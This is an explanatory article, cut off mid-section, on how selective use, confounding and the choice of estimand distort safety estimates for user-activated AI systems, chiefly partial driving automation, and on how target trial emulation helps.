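# Estimating whether a deployed AI system reduces harm when users choose when to use it

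## Why a low harm rate during use can mislead

Many AI systems run only when a person chooses to use them. A driver turns on automated steering on the freeway and turns it off in town. A doctor uses a diagnostic model for some patients and not others, and a programmer gives certain tasks to a coding agent and keeps the rest. To find out whether such a system makes people safer, companies and researchers usually start by counting the crashes, missed diagnoses or deleted files that occurred while it was on, relative to how much it was used. This rate is easy to collect and often low. Sometimes it is low because the system prevents harm. But people may also be turning the system on mostly when little is likely to go wrong, in which case the rate would be just as low if the system prevented nothing.

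### Rates, ratios and the missing comparison

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Exposure is usually measured in miles for driving, patient visits for medicine, and tasks for a software assistant. Ten crashes in 5 million miles is a rate of 2 per million miles. That rate alone is not evidence that the system prevents crashes, because it doesn't measure how many would have happened in the same driving without the system. Analysts therefore compute a rate ratio, which is the harm rate with the system divided by the harm rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half as many harmful events per mile, and anything above 1 means a higher harm rate with the system. A ratio computed directly from totals, without adjusting for differences in conditions, is called a crude rate ratio.

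Knowing whether the system reduced harm would require knowing what would have happened on the same trips, with the same drivers in the same weather, had it stayed off. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because each trip happens only once. The system can be compared with other trips on which drivers left it off, but those trips may have been harder or easier from the start. For example, drivers crash more in the rain. If they also tend to drive manually in the rain, manual trips will include more of the wet-weather crashes, and the system will look better than it is. A condition like rain, which affects both whether people use the system and how likely harm is, is called a confounder.

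A randomised trial deals with confounders by taking the choice away from the user. If a coin toss before every trip decided whether the system was on, rain and everything else that affects harm, including conditions nobody had thought to record, would be split about equally between trips with the system on and trips with it off. Any remaining differences would be due to chance and would shrink as trips accumulate. Once a product is on sale, users usually decide when to turn the system on, and they have reasons for their choices. This leads to selective use, in which users turn a system on more in some conditions than in others.

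### A system that does nothing

An invented example shows how much selective use can distort a crude rate ratio. A fleet of cars drives 100 million miles, half of them easy (such as on a dry, open freeway) and half hard. The cars average 1 crash per million easy miles and 5 per million hard miles. They have an automated system that has no effect on crashes. Drivers like it on easy roads and distrust it on hard ones, so they use it for 90% of the easy miles and 10% of the hard miles.

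| | Easy miles | Hard miles | All miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 45 million, 45 crashes | 5 million, 25 crashes | 50 million, 70 crashes | 1.4 |
| System off | 5 million, 5 crashes | 45 million, 225 crashes | 50 million, 230 crashes | 4.6 |

The crude rate ratio is 1.4 divided by 4.6, or 0.30. The manufacturer could truthfully announce 70% fewer crashes per mile with the system on, even though the system prevented no crashes. The crash rate is 1 per million easy miles and 5 per million hard miles, whether the system is on or off. The crude rates differ only because hard miles make up a tenth of the driving with the system on and nine tenths of the driving with it off.

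The same calculation works for any numbers. Let *k* be how many times riskier a hard mile is than an easy one, *s* the share of system-on miles that are hard, and *u* the share of system-off miles that are hard. The average rate with the system on is the easy-mile rate multiplied by (1 − *s*) + *ks*, and likewise with *u* for the system off. The easy-mile rate cancels, so for a system with no effect

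crude rate ratio = (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*u*).

With *k* = 5, *s* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.9, this formula gives 0.30 again. Selective use alone cannot push the ratio below 1/*k*, which is 0.2 here, even if drivers use the system on every easy mile and no hard one. It can therefore fully explain a ratio of 0.1 only if driving conditions, taken together, differ at least tenfold in risk. A system that increases crashes can still appear to reduce them. If this one doubled the crash rate on both easy and hard miles, the crude ratio would double to 0.61, and the buyer would still read of a 39% reduction.

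### When drivers switch automation on

How much of this happens depends on what users do, and the best public evidence is about partial driving automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) defines these systems as ones that steer and control speed while the driver does the rest of the driving and watches for hazards and failures. Engineers call this SAE Level 2. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise.

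Driving has unusually good data, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Miles are a natural measure of exposure, crashes leave police and insurance records, and many cars transmit data to their makers. Naturalistic driving studies have also recorded thousands of people driving their own cars. But there are large gaps. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) points out that public crash databases seldom show whether a Level 2 system was on or how much people use it. Comparisons of driving with the system on and off have therefore depended on manufacturers' data. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve these systems, but the NTSB judged those reports likely to be incomplete, partly because Ford's transmitted data did not include direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment.

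The pattern is clearest for road type. A naturalistic study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles, much of that around Boston. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) draws on the study's results and reports that 93% of Autopilot distance was on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual distance. *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (Della Cava, 2018) reports that Autopilot was on for 36% of all miles in the project. The two sources cover slightly different groups of cars, but together they imply that drivers used Autopilot for nearly two thirds of their miles on these faster roads and about one in twenty of their miles on other roads.

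Those fast roads are mostly freeways, which are safer per mile. In an earlier American study of some 3,500 drivers, Goodall found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it. Putting *k* = 2.01, *s* = 0.07 and *u* = 0.70 into the formula gives 0.63. So even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, road type alone could have made its crash rate 37% lower than that of manual driving. The average gap in Tesla's own reports for 2018 to 2021 was 43%. The shares are rough because the MIT sample was small and dates from early 2018, and because some roads with a 55 mph limit are not freeways. Tesla has since extended its automation to city streets, so the 93% figure applies only to early Autopilot.

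The contrast is even greater for Super Cruise. Using a 2021 study of Cadillac drivers by Gershon and colleagues, Goodall estimated that freeways accounted for 99% of the distance driven with Super Cruise and about 47% of the distance driven manually. Most of that difference comes from the system's design. LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* that drivers could enable the system only on compatible roads, which at the time were freeways mapped by General Motors. A crude rate ratio is equally wrong whether the driver or the engineer keeps the system off hard roads. An analyst can look up an engineering limit and exclude the roads beyond it, but can't do the same for drivers' preferences because those have no published boundary.

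Those preferences were strong even on the mapped freeways, where drivers had Super Cruise on for only 18% of the distance. LeBlanc, Kiefer and their colleagues, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, tracked 2,636 Cadillacs for 14 months. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, a follow-up by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covered 5,829 newer vehicles for 10 months. Both studies give their results as odds ratios. If drivers have the system on for 20% of miles in the rain, the odds of it being on are 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 1.67 for dry weather raises those odds to 1.67 to 4, or about 29% of miles.

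| Condition that favours use | Odds ratio, 2,636 vehicles | Odds ratio, 5,829 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 6.87 | 2.10 |
| Outside urban areas | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Night | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| No rain | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| Straight or gently curving road | 1.47 | – |

The two analyses made different comparisons, so the drop in the traffic row doesn't show that drivers changed their habits. The 2022 analysis compared free-flowing traffic with all other traffic. The follow-up compared fully free-flowing traffic with traffic that flowed freely half the time, and accounted for the other conditions at the same time. Nearly every row suggests easier driving. The night row is ambiguous because darkness makes hazards harder to see, but the roads are emptier.

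Drivers also choose when to use the system within these categories. On matched stretches of road in congested traffic, median speeds in the 2022 study were 2.0 mph higher with Super Cruise on than under manual control. The researchers suggest that drivers were using it when traffic was moving more freely. An analyst who only sorted miles into "congested" and "free-flowing" would miss this.

The 2022 study also shows how low counts can mislead. In 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, no car had a crash serious enough to set off its automatic collision alert. But there were also no such alerts in the rest of these cars' freeway driving, or in the freeway driving of 1,175 comparison Cadillacs without the system. At this scale, the zero count with Super Cruise on therefore doesn't show that the system reduced serious crashes.

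Drivers' explanations fit the telemetry. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which extended automation beyond highways. People described taking over in bad weather, on roads with missing lane markings and on unfamiliar routes. FSD Beta users also described taking over in heavy traffic. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are.

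Some of the selection happens from moment to moment during a drive. Goodall notes that drivers often disengage Autopilot to change lanes or prepare for an exit, both of which are riskier than staying in lane. The software may also hand over control itself. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which also makes it hard for human drivers to see. It can be difficult to separate drivers' choices from effects of the system. In the follow-up Super Cruise study, cars changed lanes 54% to 75% less often per mile with the system on. This may be because automation makes drivers content to stay in their lane, or because drivers who intend to weave through traffic take control first.

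Users' habits also change when the product changes. For *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) lent volunteers a Volvo with one of two versions of its Pilot Assist software. According to *Is automation used where it's intended?*, a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, drivers with the newer version used it for 20% of their freeway miles, compared with 11% for the older version. After an update like that, a crude rate ratio can change simply because people have started using the system in different places.

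### Selection towards harder conditions

Selective use can also make a system look worse than it is. If the drivers in the invented fleet reversed their habits, and used the useless system for 10% of easy miles and 90% of hard ones, the crude rate ratio would be 3.3. A system that halved crashes on every kind of road would have a ratio of 1.6, so it would appear to increase crashes. The same can happen in medicine. A doctor who consults an AI only about puzzling cases will record more wrong diagnoses with it than without it, even if it improves every one of those consultations.

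Some drivers may turn on automation because they are drunk or exhausted. If so, the miles driven with the system on include some of the most dangerous driving. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and two people died. The NTSB attributed the crash to a driver impaired by alcohol, perhaps also by cannabis, and probably distracted by a phone. Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026) describes a similar crash on Interstate 70 in Indiana. In KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, a 22-year-old told authorities that he had fallen asleep with his car in self-driving mode.

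These cases show that impaired people drive with automation on, but not that they use it more than sober people do, because nobody has counted the miles impaired people drive with it on and with it off. Some of the interviews suggest the opposite. Several of Nordhoff and De Winter's respondents switched FSD Beta off when tired because supervising it took more attention than driving, and one said "you can't use it when you're impaired in any way". Both habits may exist, since a system that needs constant correction plausibly puts tired drivers off and a smooth hands-free one plausibly attracts them. The direction of the bias would then differ between products. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) describes a project that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months, to study whether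 people start automation when they are getting drowsy or planning to do something distracting.

The direction of the bias can also depend on which harm one measures, even for the same drivers on the same roads. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) gave 30 commuters near Salt Lake City a partially automated car for six to eight weeks and filmed them on the interstate. The commuters used automation less when congestion, roadworks or weather made driving more demanding. On most days they could use it as they liked, but on one randomly chosen day a week the researchers told them to leave it off. The researchers could therefore compare automated driving with both the manual driving that commuters chose and the manual driving they were told to do.

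Drivers showed more yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding, and texted more, with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Neither difference was statistically significant when automated driving was compared with manual driving on days when the researchers had ruled automation out, though with only 30 drivers the study could have missed a modest real effect. Drivers also spent significantly more time on texting, calls, the radio and other side activities during manual driving on those assigned days than when they chose to drive manually. The system was off in both cases, so it cannot have caused that difference. The researchers' explanation is that people take over when the road demands attention, and a demanding road keeps them awake and off their phones. This habit would lower automation's crash rate, but it also made drivers using automation look sleepier and more distracted.

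## What "reduces harm" can mean

An analyst who removed every confounder would still have to decide which effect to estimate. A driver deciding whether to turn on a driving system wants to know whether it will make the next few miles safer, while city officials want to know whether fewer people will get hurt once thousands of residents own cars with the system. In the same year, the same system could make the driver's trip safer and increase injuries across the city, or the reverse. Statisticians call the effect a study sets out to estimate its estimand, which specifies whom the effect applies to, under which conditions, and compared with what.

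### Four estimands

The use effect is the change in harm caused by having the system on rather than off in the situations where people turn it on. The effect of universal use is the change caused by having it on for all driving, including on roads where drivers now leave it off. The availability effect is the change in total harm caused by giving people the system, however much they use it. Many studies measure only the change in harm per mile, which differs from the change in total harm if owners start to drive more. The per-mile and total availability effects are therefore distinct, making four effects in all.

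Each effect would need a different randomised trial. For the use effect, each time a driver pressed the button, researchers would randomise whether the system came on. For universal use, they would randomly assign cars to drive with it always on or always off. For availability, they would give it to a random half of buyers, let them use it as they liked, and count crashes per mile or per owner. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing out such a trial before analysing observational data, partly because this makes the causal question less ambiguous.

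The use effect and the effect of universal use have standard counterparts in statistics. *Y*¹ is the outcome with the system on, *Y*⁰ is the outcome with it off, and *A* = 1 marks stretches of driving where the driver turned it on. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines the average effect, which corresponds to universal use, as E[*Y*¹ − *Y*⁰], and the effect on the treated, which corresponds to the use effect, as E[*Y*¹ − *Y*⁰ | *A* = 1]. The effect on the untreated, E[*Y*¹ − *Y*⁰ | *A* = 0], is useful for planning an expansion, such as taking a freeway system into town. According to *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), researchers without a randomised trial most often estimate the average effect or the effect on the treated. These two are equal if the system helps by the same amount everywhere, but they differ if drivers choose sensibly and use it where it helps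 most.

With rate ratios, the relations between the four are simple. Let *q* be the share of all crashes that, without the system, would have happened in the situations where drivers now turn it on. Let *R* be the rate ratio for the use effect, and *E* the ratio the system would have everywhere else. Let *S* be the crash rate on miles driven with the system off, relative to what it would have been had the driver never owned the system. *S* is 1 if owning it doesn't change manual driving. Finally, let *M* be the owners' total mileage relative to what they would have driven without it. Then

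universal use = *qR* + (1 − *q*)*E*

availability per mile = *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S*

total harm = availability per mile × *M*.

The weight *q* is a share of crashes rather than miles, because a system can prevent more crashes where more would have happened. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of crashes. An average driver who used automation on every interstate mile would therefore have it on for about a quarter of their miles but only about a tenth of their crash risk.

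### One system, four answers

Suppose a group of owners would drive 100 million miles a year without the system and have 200 crashes. They turn it on in situations that would have produced 40 of those crashes, and it prevents half of those 40. Elsewhere it would increase crashes by a fifth, so they leave it off. Because driving is now less tiring, they drive 10% more, in the same mix of conditions as before.

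| Estimand | Crashes without the system | Crashes with the system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use effect | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Universal use, same mileage | 200 | 212 | 1.06 |
| Availability, same mileage | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Total harm, 10% more miles | 200 | 198 | 0.99 |

The manufacturer could truthfully tell drivers that the system halves their crashes when they use it. But all these owners together would have only two fewer crashes a year, and a law requiring them to keep the system on would cause 12 more.

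The last row also depends on where the extra driving happens. Say the owners originally drove 40 million miles in the situations where they now use the system and 60 million elsewhere. If all 10 million extra miles were in those situations, with the system on, they would add 5 crashes, for a total of 185. If they were all elsewhere, with the system off, they would add about 27, for a total of 207. So knowing how much more people drive isn't enough to tell whether total harm rises or falls.

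### Comparing cars and comparing miles

Lennox and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying crashes with partial automation. An equipped-versus-unequipped study compares cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, regardless of whether the system was on. A use-versus-non-use study compares the same cars with the system on and off.

Studies that compare equipped and unequipped cars aim to estimate the availability effect, but which version they estimate depends on the denominator. Cicchino divided crashes by miles driven. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body whose studies Lennox and colleagues review, divided claims by the number of years the cars were insured. A car driven 10% more miles has more opportunities to crash within an insured year, so only the institute's method counts the harm from extra driving.

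In both cases, driving with the system off dilutes the effect. If *S* is 1, the per-mile formula becomes 1 − *q*(1 − *R*), so a system that halves crashes in use appears to reduce them by only 10% when *q* is 0.2. Cicchino's figures suggest that *q* is often much smaller. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported US crashes were interstate crashes of the types that partial automation might prevent (rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures). If drivers used the system for half of that driving, the share would fall to 3%, and preventing half of those crashes would cut the overall crash rate by 1.5%.

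Effects this small are very hard to detect. Suppose two groups of cars drive equal distances, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard approximation, they need about 50 crashes in the unequipped group to detect a 50% reduction, about 1,500 for a 10% reduction, and about 70,000 for a 1.5% reduction. Researchers can reduce the dilution by counting only relevant crashes on relevant roads, as Cicchino did, but many owners hardly use the system even there. In one of the Super Cruise studies that Cicchino cites, 28% of equipped vehicles never used it. Among the rest, nearly half had it on for less than 10% of the distance where it was available.

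Dilution is smaller for features that work in the background. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) pooled records from nine carmakers in a partnership with the US road safety regulator. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 50% less often per mile than cars without it (95% confidence interval 47% to 53%). For lane-keeping systems, the reduction in single-vehicle road-departure crashes was 13%, with an interval from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. Cicchino cites research in which only about half of drivers kept lane-departure prevention switched on, so dilution may explain part of the difference between the two reductions.

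An analyst who knows *q* can correct for the dilution by dividing the measured reduction by *q*. In the worked case, dividing the 10% reduction by 0.2 recovers the 50% reduction while the system is in use. But dividing also magnifies any other difference between the groups. If people who bought the system would have had 3% fewer crashes anyway, the calculation would give 64% instead of 50%. Such differences are a realistic concern, since Cicchino found lower crash rates for equipped Nissans even on slow roads where drivers would rarely use the system.

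Use-versus-non-use studies estimate the use effect directly. They avoid dilution, and when they compare each car with itself, they also avoid differences between buyers and non-buyers. But they are the most vulnerable to selective use, because the driver decides from moment to moment which miles go into which group. They also depend on manufacturers' data, which can be sparse. One such study of Super Cruise, reviewed by Lennox and colleagues, had only eight relevant crashes.

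### Harm outside the miles driven with the system on

A system can change how people drive even when it is off. Drivers may get out of practice at steering and judging distances, or pick up habits during automated driving that they keep when they take over. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent Volvos with partial automation to three groups of nine or ten people for four weeks and filmed them on highways to record how often they handled phones, food or controls. During manual driving, the odds of such distraction were 39% higher in the last two weeks than in the first two for one group and 53% higher for another, with no significant change in the third. No group drove the same car without automation, so the increases could reflect habits carried over from automated driving or drivers relaxing as they got used to a borrowed car. Four weeks is also too short to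 show much about lost skill.

Even a small effect of this kind matters, because most driving is still manual. If owning the system in the worked case increased crashes during manual driving by 5%, the per-mile availability ratio would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, and total harm would be 3% higher than without the system. Yet a use-versus-non-use study would make the system look safer, with its ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.48, because the manual miles used for comparison would have become more dangerous.

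The evidence that automation makes people drive more comes mostly from surveys. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) reports a survey of electric car owners in California. Among 628 Autopilot users, 36% said it had led them to travel more over long distances, and 10% said the same of local trips. The researchers also matched Tesla owners with and without Autopilot on characteristics such as age, income and commute. They estimated that Tesla owners would drive 4,884 more miles a year on average if all of them had Autopilot than if none did, with a 95% confidence interval from 411 to 9,357. For those who already had it, the estimated increase was 4,680 miles, which was not statistically significant.

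The two estimates measure different effects and are easy to confuse. The researchers' policy brief, *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2021), reports that people with partial automation drive 4,888 miles more than comparable owners without it. That wording describes the effect on existing users, but the number almost exactly matches the estimate for all Tesla owners. The brief also reports that 40% of Autopilot users would try to avoid congestion if they could not use Autopilot, so some of the extra driving may be in heavy traffic rather than on open freeways.

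Matching can't rule out that people who drive a lot are more likely to buy automation, a possibility that UC Davis' *How Partially Automated Vehicles Could Lead to More Driving* raises. Asmussen, Mondal and Bhat, in *Adoption of Partially Automated Vehicle Technology Features*, modelled purchases and mileage together, using a 2019 survey in Austin, Texas. They found instead that people inclined to drive less were more likely to have assistance features. After accounting for this, they estimated that mileage rose by between 5.0% for automatic braking alone and 18.9% for a package of automatic braking, adaptive cruise control and a backup camera. Without that adjustment, the 18.9% estimate would have been 12.6%.

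Less tiring driving alone doesn't easily explain these results. A backup camera by itself apparently raised mileage by 10.6%, which seems too much for a device that helps with reversing. Cars with all five features in the survey, which the researchers consider closest to Autopilot, showed no significant increase. The researchers suggest that owners of these cars may get annoyed and turn all the features off. Automation plausibly encourages some extra travel, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

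Harm can also fall on people outside the car. A car that brakes abruptly to avoid hitting the one ahead may be hit from behind. Insurance claims for damage the car does to others would miss this, because the driver behind would usually be held responsible. PARTS found that cars with emergency braking were struck from behind 6% less often per mile than cars without it. The interval ran from 1% to 10%, but it widened to include no change when the researchers modelled each vehicle separately. There is therefore no sign that emergency braking protects its users by putting the drivers behind them at greater risk.

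### The system and its supervisor

A driver supervises partial automation, so its crash rate measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes 100 errors per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and the driver catches 99 of them. That leaves 1 crash per million miles, which may well be better than manual driving. Without the driver, there would be 100. A good safety record under supervision therefore doesn't show that the system is safe to use unsupervised.

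A system that is safe with supervision may not stay safe with supervision. If drivers began to miss two errors in a hundred instead of one, the crash rate would double without any change in the software. Drivers' attention did change in the Volvo trial. With automation on, one group spent 5.7% of the time handling phones, food or controls in the first two weeks and 18.8% in the last two. A second group went from 7.4% to 24.7%, the only statistically significant increase. The third started at 31.8% and stayed near that level. Its members had both newer software and training that put more emphasis on the system's benefits, so Reagan and colleagues could not tell why it differed. The average crash rate over the first month of ownership may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the second year.

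Evidence about unsupervised driving has to come from cars that drive unsupervised. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But it can be hard to tell from official data which cars were unsupervised. In federal reports for 2021 to 2024, Jang counted 456 driverless crashes when including only those that listed no operator, and 576 when also including those that listed a remote operator. A remote operator may have been steering, and then a human was arguably driving.

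### Fewer crashes and fewer deaths

The answer also depends on which harm the analyst counts. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives US averages of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly one death for every 160 crashes. A system that halved crashes by preventing low-speed collisions but doubled deaths could therefore still appear much safer in a study that counts every crash equally.

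Speed is one way this might happen, since a crash at higher speed is more likely to kill. According to The Autopian's *Having driver assistance tech in your car probably causes you to speed*, a study of 24 drivers over 38,000 miles found that the drivers exceeded the limit for longer and by more with partial automation on. Selective use could explain some of this, since drivers prefer to use automation on open roads, where they can also go faster. Lennox and colleagues cite another study in which experienced drivers sped less with automation on, so it is unclear whether automation increases speeding.

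Measuring a change in deaths takes far more driving. By the same approximation, a study would need about 3.7 billion miles in the comparison group to detect a halving of deaths, and about 110 billion to detect a 10% reduction. The PARTS analysis of emergency braking, which pooled data from nine manufacturers, covered about 90 billion miles. Most studies therefore count crashes, injuries or insurance claims and leave readers to assume that deaths change in proportion.

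Jang's comparison of driverless and human-driven cars gives reason to doubt that assumption. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. Because the mix of crashes differs, the ratio of one death per 160 may not hold for driverless cars.

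Injury rates can also fall because fewer people are in the car. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, but about half of the driverless cars were empty. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is approximate because occupied cars may have been on different routes or at different times. An empty car spares the passengers who would have been inside, but that isn't evidence that the software protects its passengers.

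## Specifying the trial one would have run

A randomised trial is easy to describe for each of these four effects, but in most cases nobody has run it. An analyst with field data can still write out the trial's protocol and follow it as closely as the data allow. Epidemiologists call the hypothetical trial a target trial, and the attempt to copy it target trial emulation. They developed the method mainly for medicines, where patients and doctors decide who gets treated.

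Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, list seven parts of the protocol that an analyst should specify: eligibility criteria, the strategies under comparison, assignment, follow-up, outcome, causal contrast and analysis plan. Their main example is hormone therapy after menopause. Some observational studies compared women who were already taking oestrogen plus progestin with women who had never taken it. But the therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women started it, so the women most susceptible to that harm may already have left the group of current users. Hernán and Robins think this may be one reason the studies missed the early harm. Trying to write the protocol would have exposed the problem, because no trial could randomly assign women to have already been taking a drug for years. A study of drivers who have used automation for a year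 has the same flaw if those who had a bad first week stopped using it.

Published emulations have often left out important parts of the protocol. To address this, *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 21-item reporting guideline called TARGET. The guideline recommends that researchers describe each part of the target trial and how they matched it to their data, so that readers can see where the two differ. It also advises against the phrase "emulated trial", because readers could take it to mean a randomised trial.

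### A protocol for a driver-assistance system

The table applies this to estimating the use effect of a hands-free freeway system on serious crashes. The time periods are illustrative, and a real study would need to justify them.

| Component | Ideal trial | Emulation with field data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A driver presses the button to start the system. The car is able to engage it, and it has been off for at least five minutes. | Every minute in which the car could have engaged the system and it had been off for at least five minutes, whether or not the driver then turned it on. |
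| Strategies | "On": use the system for 15 minutes, taking over when the road or the system requires it, and turn it back on within a minute of its becoming available again. "Off": drive manually for 15 minutes. | The same strategies, identified from second-by-second logs. |
| Assignment | The car decides at random whether the system comes on. The driver knows the result. | The analyst classifies each eligible minute by whether the driver turned the system on, and adjusts for road, traffic, weather, light, speed, time at the wheel and driver. |
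| Time zero and follow-up | From the button press until a crash, the end of the trip or 15 minutes, whichever comes first. Exit ramps and local roads count. | From the moment the driver turns the system on or, for the "off" group, from the eligible minute in which the driver leaves it off. Follow-up ends in the same way. |
| Outcome | A crash that sets off an airbag, confirmed by people who don't know the assignment. | The same crashes, from telemetry linked to police and insurance records. |
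| Causal contrast | Rate ratio and rate difference for being assigned to "on" rather than "off", and for following the assigned strategy throughout. | The same contrasts, for the conditions in which drivers turned the system on. |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned, allowing for repeated entries by the same driver. Use weights to account for switching. | The same, plus adjustment for confounders. Publish the plan before examining the crashes. |

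Driving is eligible only if the system was available and the driver could have engaged it. Without this restriction, the "off" group will include driving that no trial could have assigned to automation. A map of compatible roads is a useful start, but it misses temporary obstacles such as worn lane markings, a camera blinded by low sun, or a lockout after the driver ignored warnings. Manual driving into low sun is dangerous, so including those minutes in the comparison would make the system look better than it is. The car therefore needs to record when the system was available, including when the driver left it off. For a coding agent, only tasks that the user could have given it would be eligible.

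The analyst also has to decide eligibility using only information available at time zero. Hernán and Robins warn against criteria that depend on later events, such as including only people who used a treatment during follow-up. Restricting a driving study to trips on which the driver eventually used automation would break this rule.

The two columns differ most in whether the driver pressed the button to turn the system on. In the ideal trial, everyone in the "off" group wanted the system and didn't get it. Field data contain almost no such cases, so the emulation has to use minutes in which drivers could have turned the system on but preferred not to. Confounding comes from their reasons for leaving it off, and the adjustment in the assignment row has to account for all of them.

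The same trip can enter the emulation many times. A driver who leaves the system off at 8:00 and turns it on at 8:01 belongs to the "off" group in the trial that starts at 8:00 and the "on" group in the one that starts at 8:01. Hernán and Robins describe such sequences of nested trials as valid when people are eligible more than once, provided the analyst accounts for the repetition when calculating uncertainty. Alternating between on and off also makes the design resemble a crossover trial, which their article leaves aside. Effects of earlier use can carry over into the next trial, for example if a driver is still inattentive after taking control. The five minutes with the system off before time zero are meant to reduce this carryover, but they can't remove slower changes such as loss of skill.

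The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between being assigned to "on" and being assigned to "off", whatever the driver does next. The per-protocol effect is the difference if all drivers followed their assigned strategy throughout. The two can differ greatly here, because many people in the "off" group will turn the system on within 15 minutes. The per-protocol effect is closer to the question drivers ask, but estimating it requires more assumptions.

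The outcome needs equal care because it may be detected more reliably in one group than in the other. In the hormone example, doctors who know that a patient takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer and find more of it. Similarly, if automated crashes happened more often on remote freeways with poor mobile coverage, a car manufacturer relying on transmitted data would miss a larger share of them than of manual crashes. Linking police and insurance records to the logs would reduce this bias.

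### Moments, trips and months

The protocol above assigns short stretches of driving. A trial could instead assign whole trips or months, and this choice affects which of the driver's decisions can bias the result. With short stretches, the driver decides whether to use the system after seeing the road ahead, the traffic and the weather, so nearly everything that affects the risk of a crash in the next minute can also affect that decision. To adjust for these factors, the analyst needs records as detailed as what the driver saw.

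At the start of a trip, the driver knows less. They may know the forecast and how tired they are, but not that traffic will thicken after 10 miles. Suppose there are two million trips, each with 10 miles in light traffic followed by 10 in heavy traffic. There is 1 crash per million miles in light traffic and 5 in heavy traffic, and the system has no effect on crashes. On half of the trips, picked for reasons unrelated to risk, drivers turn the system on at the start and turn it off when traffic thickens.

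Drivers have 10 crashes in 10 million miles with the system on and 110 in 30 million with it off, so the ratio of crash rates per mile is 0.27. If we instead group whole trips by whether the driver turned the system on at the start, each group has 60 crashes in 20 million miles, which gives the correct ratio of 1.

Trip-level assignment doesn't help if drivers avoid using the system on rainy days, because rain affects the choice at the start of the trip too. Trip-level assignment also dilutes any real effect. If the system prevented half of the crashes while it was on, the trip ratio would be 55 to 60, or 0.92. Real trips also differ in length and route, so the analyst would still have to adjust for both.

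With months as the unit, the analyst compares months in which a driver has access to the system with months in which they don't, and counts all crashes in both, so it no longer matters when drivers turn the system on. Months are therefore a suitable unit for estimating the availability effect, and moments for estimating the use effect. But people may subscribe for a month because they have a long holiday drive coming up, and those who subscribe may differ from those who don't. The effect is also more diluted than it is when trips are the unit.

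Comparing results across units can reveal errors. In the invented example, a system that prevented 73% of crashes while it was on would have lowered the total for trips on which drivers used it. The totals were equal, so the ratio of 0.27 is wrong. Cooper and colleagues told commuters to leave automation off on some days, which served the same purpose.

### Time zero and immortal time

Eligibility, assignment and the counting of harm should all begin at the same moment, time zero. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues show in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias* (2016) that starting them at different times can create bias even when the analyst has measured every confounder. The best-known case arises when researchers use later behaviour to decide who belongs in the treatment group. If people must collect three prescriptions over a year to count as aspirin users, nobody in the aspirin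 group can have died during that year, which epidemiologists call immortal time.

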